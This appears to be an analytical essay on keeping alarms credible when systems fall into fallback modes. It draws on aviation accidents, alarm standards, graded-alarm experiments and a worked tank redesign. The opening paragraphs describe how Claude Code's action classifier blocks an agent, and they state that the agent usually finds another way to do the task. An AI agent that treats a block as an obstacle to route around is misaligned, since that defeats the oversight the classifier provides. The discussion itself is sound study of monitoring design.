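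The classifier also avoids one kind of shared failure by ignoring the agent's explanations, which might otherwise lead it to allow a dangerous action. When it blocks an action, the alarm normally goes to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. A false alarm therefore makes the agent try once more but does not interrupt the user.

After its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Dangerous requests are probably more common after these repeated blocks than in an ordinary session. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, though the classifier may repeat the same mistake within a task. The prompts that follow deserve more attention than usual, but users have learned from ordinary sessions that nearly all prompts are harmless. Neither of Anthropic's posts reports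 how often users approve prompts after this fallback.

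## Design, training and rules that keep alarms credible across modes

Operators bring their normal habits into a fallback mode, whether they are approving an AI agent's commands or flying an airliner. Designers can change the alarm when the mode changes, or make it easier to see what the alarm now means. Researchers have tested very few of these remedies in a real fallback mode, so much of the evidence for them comes from accidents and single-mode experiments.

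### Changing the alarm with the mode

A low-flow alarm on a pipe is useful while the pump should be running but a nuisance once an operator has switched the pump off. In state-based alarming, the control system works out which state the plant is in and moves alarm thresholds, changes priorities or suppresses alarms accordingly. The main alarm-management standards for process plants, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, provide for this kind of suppression, as does EEMUA 191, a British industry guide.

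Aircraft makers do something similar for each phase of flight. FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), the agency's guidance on cockpit alerts, recommends inhibiting an alert if responding to it could be hazardous, if the crew does not need the information, or if one higher-level alert can replace several. Designers should also document tests or analyses showing that the inhibition does not reduce safety. That is hard to show for every situation. For example, TCAS II inhibits its commands near the ground for a good reason, but the crew over the Potomac needed a command when they were inhibited.

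The system can also assess the state incorrectly. Flight 447's computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid because the measured airspeed was very low, which silenced a correct stall warning.

An illustrative calculation shows what such a mistake can cost. Take a detector that catches 95% of hazards with a false alarm rate of 1%, and assume that the fault leaves it intact. As in the earlier example, the hazard is present in one check in 1,000 in normal mode and one in 20 in the fallback mode, and a miss is four times as bad as a needless response. The best thresholds are then

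normal mode: β = 999 × 1/4 ≈ 250

fallback mode: β = 19 × 1/4 = 4.75

In normal mode, a reading should be about 250 times likelier under "hazard" than under "no hazard" before the alarm sounds. In the fallback mode, much weaker evidence is enough. With the bell curves of signal detection theory, the two thresholds perform as follows:

| Actual mode | Threshold in use | Hazards missed | Alarms that are true |
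|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 28% | 66% |
| Normal | Fallback | 6% | 10% |
| Fallback | Fallback | 6% | 85% |
| Fallback | Normal | 28% | 99% |

If the alarm keeps its normal threshold after the fallback begins, it misses about five times as many hazards as it should. The operator would have little reason to suspect this, because nearly every alarm that sounds is true. Using the lower fallback threshold in normal mode is easier to notice, because nine alarms in ten are then false. So when the mode is uncertain, the lower threshold is safer, unless responding to an alarm is itself dangerous.

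### Naming the cause of the fallback

The central display on Flight 447 listed the consequences of the airspeed failure but not its cause. According to the BEA, the messages also replaced one another quickly, which made them harder to interpret. The message "PROT LOST" was too broad because the aircraft still limited the load on its structure. Alternate law has several versions that keep different protections, and only a small red flag beside the speed scale explicitly showed which one was active.

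The BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for when the computers reject the airspeeds, and to decide when a visual signal should accompany the sound of a stall warning. Two further recommendations concerned the flight director, whose bars had indicated a climb during the stall warning. The BEA wanted the bars to disappear or show suitable commands in that situation, and asked for a review of whether the crew should have to switch them back on after they disappear.

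When the BEA published these recommendations in July 2012, Air France had already replaced its Pitot probes, and EASA had told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeeds had been consistent for 30 seconds. FlightGlobal later reported new software for the A330 and A340 that prevents reconnection while the airspeeds are unreliable. EASA proposed to make this software compulsory. These measures make the fault rarer or limit its consequences, but they do not identify its cause for the crew.

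Airbus came closer to the BEA's idea on the smaller A320 family. ATSB's *AO-2015-107-SI-02* (2019) describes a problem with the NAV ADR DISAGREE alert, which could mean that either the airspeed or the angle-of-attack readings disagreed. The crew had to follow a procedure to find out which. If the airspeed readings had briefly failed and then recovered, the crew would find that they agreed and could wrongly blame the angle-of-attack sensors. The aircraft's status page would then show "RISK OF UNDUE STALL WARN", giving the crew an official reason to disregard a correct stall warning.

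Airbus told the ATSB in January 2019 that it would make three changes:

- The alert would get a higher priority, so that crews would see it immediately in a similar event.
- The line about undue stall warnings would disappear, because Airbus had concluded that it applied only to theoretical cases.
- A new red warning, NAV ALL SPD UNCERTAIN, would tell the crew that the airspeeds were unreliable and direct them to the right procedure.

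Airbus planned to introduce the red warning on new A320-family aircraft in 2019 and to offer it as a retrofit for eligible older ones. The ATSB was satisfied that the changes would solve the problem once they reached the fleet, but it based this judgement on the design and not on measurements of how crews responded. It also does not follow that the A330, the type that crashed in 2009, received the same warning.

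The deleted line was meant to tell crews which alarms they could still trust, but it relied on a diagnosis that could be wrong and overstated the risk of a false alarm. Designers need good evidence that a fault affects an alarm before they label that alarm doubtful.

Boeing's new system for the 737 MAX shows pilots which sensor has failed. The aircraft has two vanes that measure the angle of attack, and software monitors check whether each works properly. At take-off, a working vane's reading briefly rises to a high value, then settles near zero as the aircraft gains speed. If a bird hits a vane, its reading can jump to a very high value and the vane can lose its heating current. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), five such monitors either block a faulty reading or replace it with a default value. The pilots' main displays then show "AOA FAIL" and identify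 the left or right vane.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every past vane failure. The company does not say how many failures there were, or how often the monitors would have rejected a working vane. The rate of false rejections matters because failures are rare. If a vane failed on one flight in 100,000 and the monitors wrongly rejected a working one equally often, half of all "AOA FAIL" alerts would be false.

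Fixing the sensor reduces the need for other measures to keep alarms credible. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors* that the FAA proposed a directive for the 737 after frozen vanes set off false stick shakers on another airliner, the MD-90.

### Alarms graded by likelihood

An ordinary alarm has one threshold, so it sounds the same whether the evidence is weak or strong. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, adds a second, higher threshold. Readings between the two thresholds produce a "warning", meaning there may be a hazard, and readings above both produce an "alarm", which is much more likely to be true.

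Sixty people tried the two designs in the simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues used for their cry-wolf experiments. In every 100 containers, both designs responded to the same 68. The ordinary design gave a red alarm for all of them, while the graded design gave 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms, of which 14 were true.

| | Ordinary red alarm | Graded: red alarm | Graded: amber warning |
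|---|---|---|---|
| No check possible: obeyed | 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Check possible: obeyed at once | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Check possible: checked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with the graded alarm trusted it more, completed more of their other work, and made fewer wrong decisions when they could not check its warnings. But the cry-wolf effect had moved to the amber warnings, and people ignored more than two thirds of those they could not check. A graded alarm therefore protects the credibility of its top level but makes the level below less credible.

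In *Fault diagnosis with multi-state alarms in a nuclear power control simulator* (2012), participants also performed better and reported more trust with three-state alarms than with two-state ones. *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant* (2015) found the same with undergraduates and a simplified plant simulation.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) reports a less favourable result. In the experiment, 18 graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for weapons and other forbidden items, with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Each student used a two-message version ("Danger" and "Safe") and a four-message version, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain judgements. Performance did not differ significantly between the versions at 70% or 80% reliability. At 90%, students did worse with four messages than with two. Their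 sensitivity (d′) with four messages was 1.87, whereas the aid alone would have scored 2.56.

Only six students used the 90% aid, so this finding needs repeating. The settings suggest one reason why grading might help less with a good detector. The less certain messages appeared on about 64 of every 100 images with the weakest aid but only 16 with the best, so grading usually gave users of the best aid no new information. This does not explain why they did worse, and Zhou's response times are inconclusive.

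Graded alarms also need care when the base rate changes with the mode. In Zhou's experiment, 30% of bags contained a forbidden item, and with the best aid 43% of "Warning" messages and 89% of "Danger" messages were true. If only 3% of bags contained one, the same detector's "Warning" would be true 5% of the time and its "Danger" 37%. The same label can therefore change in meaning between modes as much as an ordinary alarm does. To prevent this, designers would have to set the upper threshold separately for each mode, which again requires the system to identify the mode.

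### Giving operators something to check against

Participants in Manzey's experiments rarely dismissed alarms they could easily check. The BEA thought pilots would make better sense of a stall warning if they could see the angle of attack, the aircraft's energy and its flight limits. Such a display works in a fallback only if it doesn't depend on the failed sensor. In its guidance, the FAA tells designers to consider whether one failure could disable both a system and the alert that reports its failure. The same question applies to an alert and the instrument used to check it.

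Checking also takes time, and how much time is worth spending depends on the mode. Let k be the cost of the effort, and D the extra harm if the hazard is real and the operator responds late. With C_f and C_m as the costs of a needless response and a missed hazard, a check that always gives the right answer is worthwhile when

k + PPV × D < the smaller of (1 − PPV) × C_f and PPV × C_m

The right-hand side is the expected loss from obeying or ignoring the alarm without checking it, whichever is lower. In the earlier example, where C_f is 1 and C_m is 4, this loss is about 0.35 in normal mode (a PPV of 9%) and 0.5 in the fallback mode (a PPV of 50%). If delay does no harm, checking is worth more effort in the fallback mode.

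Suppose delay adds one unit of harm when the hazard is real. In normal mode, the check is still worthwhile if it takes less than about 0.26 units of effort. In fallback mode, the expected harm from delay is already 0.5 units, so even an effortless check is not worthwhile and the operator should respond at once. An operator who has learned to check every alarm in normal mode may therefore spend too long checking in fallback mode.

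Designers can reduce the delay by placing the comparison beside the alarm instead of behind a menu, and they can reduce the effort of checking by grading alarms. In the chemical plant experiment, people with the ordinary alarm completed less other work when they had the option to check. This didn't happen with the graded alarm, because people obeyed most red alarms immediately.

### Letting the crew silence a false alarm

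A false alarm that will not stop makes it harder to diagnose the fault behind it. The American certification rule, FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), requires that pilots have a way to silence the attention-getting part of an alert if the alerting function has failed and the alert interferes with safe flying. The control must not be so easy to reach that a pilot could use it by accident or reflex, and the cockpit must clearly show when the alert is off. Under the guidance, pulling a circuit breaker is not acceptable as the primary way to silence an alert.

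The 737 MAX entered service without a dedicated switch to shut off its stick shaker, and one Lion Air crew flew from take-off to landing with theirs active. Canada's regulator required Boeing to add a switch as a condition of the aircraft's return to service. According to FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the US Congress later required an enhanced angle-of-attack system to monitor the sensors and a means to shut off stall and overspeed alerts, or their equivalents. The deadlines run from the certification of the largest model, the MAX 10.

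The FAA approved the MAX 10 on October 20, 2026 (KJZZ, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). From October 20, 2027, it may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX without the improvements, and from October 20, 2029, nobody may operate a MAX that lacks them. The FAA required the enhanced system before it approved the MAX 10 (CAPA, *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10*, 2026). The smaller MAX 7, which the FAA certified on August 3, also had to have an updated alerting system (FAA, 2026).

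The retrofit of aircraft already in service is at an earlier stage. Boeing has been building new aircraft with the necessary wiring, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*. In December 2025, the FAA told US airlines in *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* to expect instructions for installing the hardware after the MAX 10's certification. As the certificate holder, Boeing has to pay for the retrofit.

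A silencing switch lets pilots turn off true alarms as well as false ones. The captain of Aeroperú 603 was sure that a genuine stall warning was false, and with such a switch he could have turned it off. The "AOA FAIL" alert should help crews decide whether to use the switch, because it is evidence that the sensor is at fault. But Boeing's engineers describe the switch as a backup for failures that the monitors don't detect. In those cases there may be no "AOA FAIL" alert, so the crew would have to use airspeed, pitch and thrust to judge whether the stick shaker is false, a judgement the Aeroperú crew got wrong.

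### Practice with unexpected alarms

Before the Flight 447 accident, Air France pilots practised handling unreliable airspeed in scenarios they knew in advance. A simulator could also show the fault only as a disagreement between speed displays, without any of the alarms that accompanied it in flight. The BEA concluded that this training did not prepare pilots for the surprise of a real failure or the many forms it could take.

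In the summer of 2009, Air France added a simulator session that included high-altitude flight in alternate law, an approach to a stall with the warning sounding, and a landing without airspeed readings. The same year, EASA issued a non-mandatory bulletin recommending that airlines ensure their crews could recognise and handle unreliable airspeed. In 2012 the BEA asked EASA to include every fallback law in training for each aircraft type and to build surprise into the scenarios.

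The BEA describes Air France's session but gives no measurement of its effect. It also points out that certification has no defined method for checking whether a training programme is suitable. Among the experiments already described, only the simulator study of landings in windshear measured a benefit from hearing an alarm beforehand. Pilots who had already heard the alarm on an easy landing were less likely to miss it. That gain came within a single session, and part of it may have come from getting used to the simulator, so it does not show that a yearly exercise would help months later.

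Training also shapes how often operators expect an alarm to be true. If every stall warning in the simulator is true, pilots practise recovering from a stall but not deciding whether to believe the warning. If instructors make half the warnings false to correct this, pilots may become too sceptical of a warning that is usually true in the degraded mode. Instructors could include both kinds and tell pilots afterwards how the mix compares with the one expected in service, though nobody may know that figure for a rare fallback.

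### What the rules require

Several rules and standards require designers to consider how people will supervise a degraded system. The FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2003) recommends that automation inform users of its operating mode and any failure or degradation. It requires testing in both normal and failure modes, and warns that higher trust is not always better.

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, resist the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override or stop it. As passed, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending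 on the type of system.

Article 14, the American cockpit rule and the guidance on that rule give no minimum PPV for any mode. The cockpit rule requires an alert to disappear when its condition ends, but has no provision for an alert whose data become invalid while the condition continues, as happened on Flight 447.

A regulator could require an estimate of the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV) in each mode, along with the base rate and consequences assumed, and compare the estimate with service records. This would be better than requiring a single PPV, because the PPV that justifies a response depends on the consequences of responding to a false alarm and of ignoring a true one, and the designer does not control the base rate.

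### One alarm redesigned for two modes

The chemical tank described earlier shows how several of these remedies fit together. In the old design, the high-level alarm stayed enabled after the level sensor failed, although it then used an estimate that soon became worthless. Only the gauge on the side of the tank showed the real level.

Suppose the tank holds 10,000 litres and the pump can add at most 200 litres a minute. The alarm sounds at 9,000 litres, at least five minutes before an overflow. Reading the gauge takes up to five minutes, and the reading may be wrong by up to 300 litres.

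In the new design, the fallback has no best guess of the level. It uses the highest level possible since the last gauge reading, assuming that the pump runs at full speed and nothing leaves the tank:

highest possible level = gauge reading + 300 + 200 × minutes since the reading

If the gauge reads 6,000 litres, the tank cannot be full for at least 18.5 minutes. The system therefore prompts the operator for another reading after 13.5 minutes, which leaves five minutes to get it.

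| | Normal mode | Fallback mode |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Measured level | "LEVEL SENSOR FAILED", "HIGH-LEVEL ALARM OFF", the last gauge reading and the highest possible level |
| Sounds | High-level alarm at 9,000 litres | A different tone with the message "READ GAUGE" |
| Suppressed | Gauge prompts | The high-level alarm and any other alarm that uses the failed sensor |
| Operator's task | Close the valve | Read the gauge and enter the result |
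| Automatic action | None | The valve closes on entry to the mode until the first reading, and again whenever the highest possible level reaches 10,000 litres |
| Recorded | Each alarm, the true level if known, and the response | The cause and time of the change, each prompt and reading, and the response |

The valve closes at first because the sensor may have been wrong for some time before the system detected the fault. When the sensor works again, the high-level alarm stays off until the operator has confirmed one sensor reading against the gauge. The screen shows anyone who takes over during the fallback which mode is active and which alarm is off.

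This safety reduces production and gives the operator more work. If the tank actually gains 80 litres a minute, the second reading will be 7,480 litres and the next prompt will come about six minutes later. The third reading will be about 8,370 litres, and the prompt after that will come in less than two minutes. After about half an hour, the operator will have to stay by the gauge or close the valve. The operator will usually find room left in the tank when prompted, but each prompt is a request to check the level, not a warning that the tank is full.

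The design still depends on detecting the sensor failure. If the sensor sticks at 5,000 litres and the system does not detect the fault, the tank stays in normal mode and overflows without an alarm. The system could compare the sensor reading with the pump's running time and switch to the fallback when the two do not match. This check would also miss some failures and raise false alarms, and each false alarm would stop production until someone reads the gauge.

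From these records, the plant can calculate the PPV of the high-level alarm, count the overflows that occurred in each mode, and see how often the system entered the fallback while the sensor was working. Rates of rare events will take a long time to estimate. If ten of the first 20 high-level alarms are true, the 95% confidence interval for the PPV runs from about 27% to 73%. The plant may therefore need to combine records from many similar tanks, keeping each mode separate.
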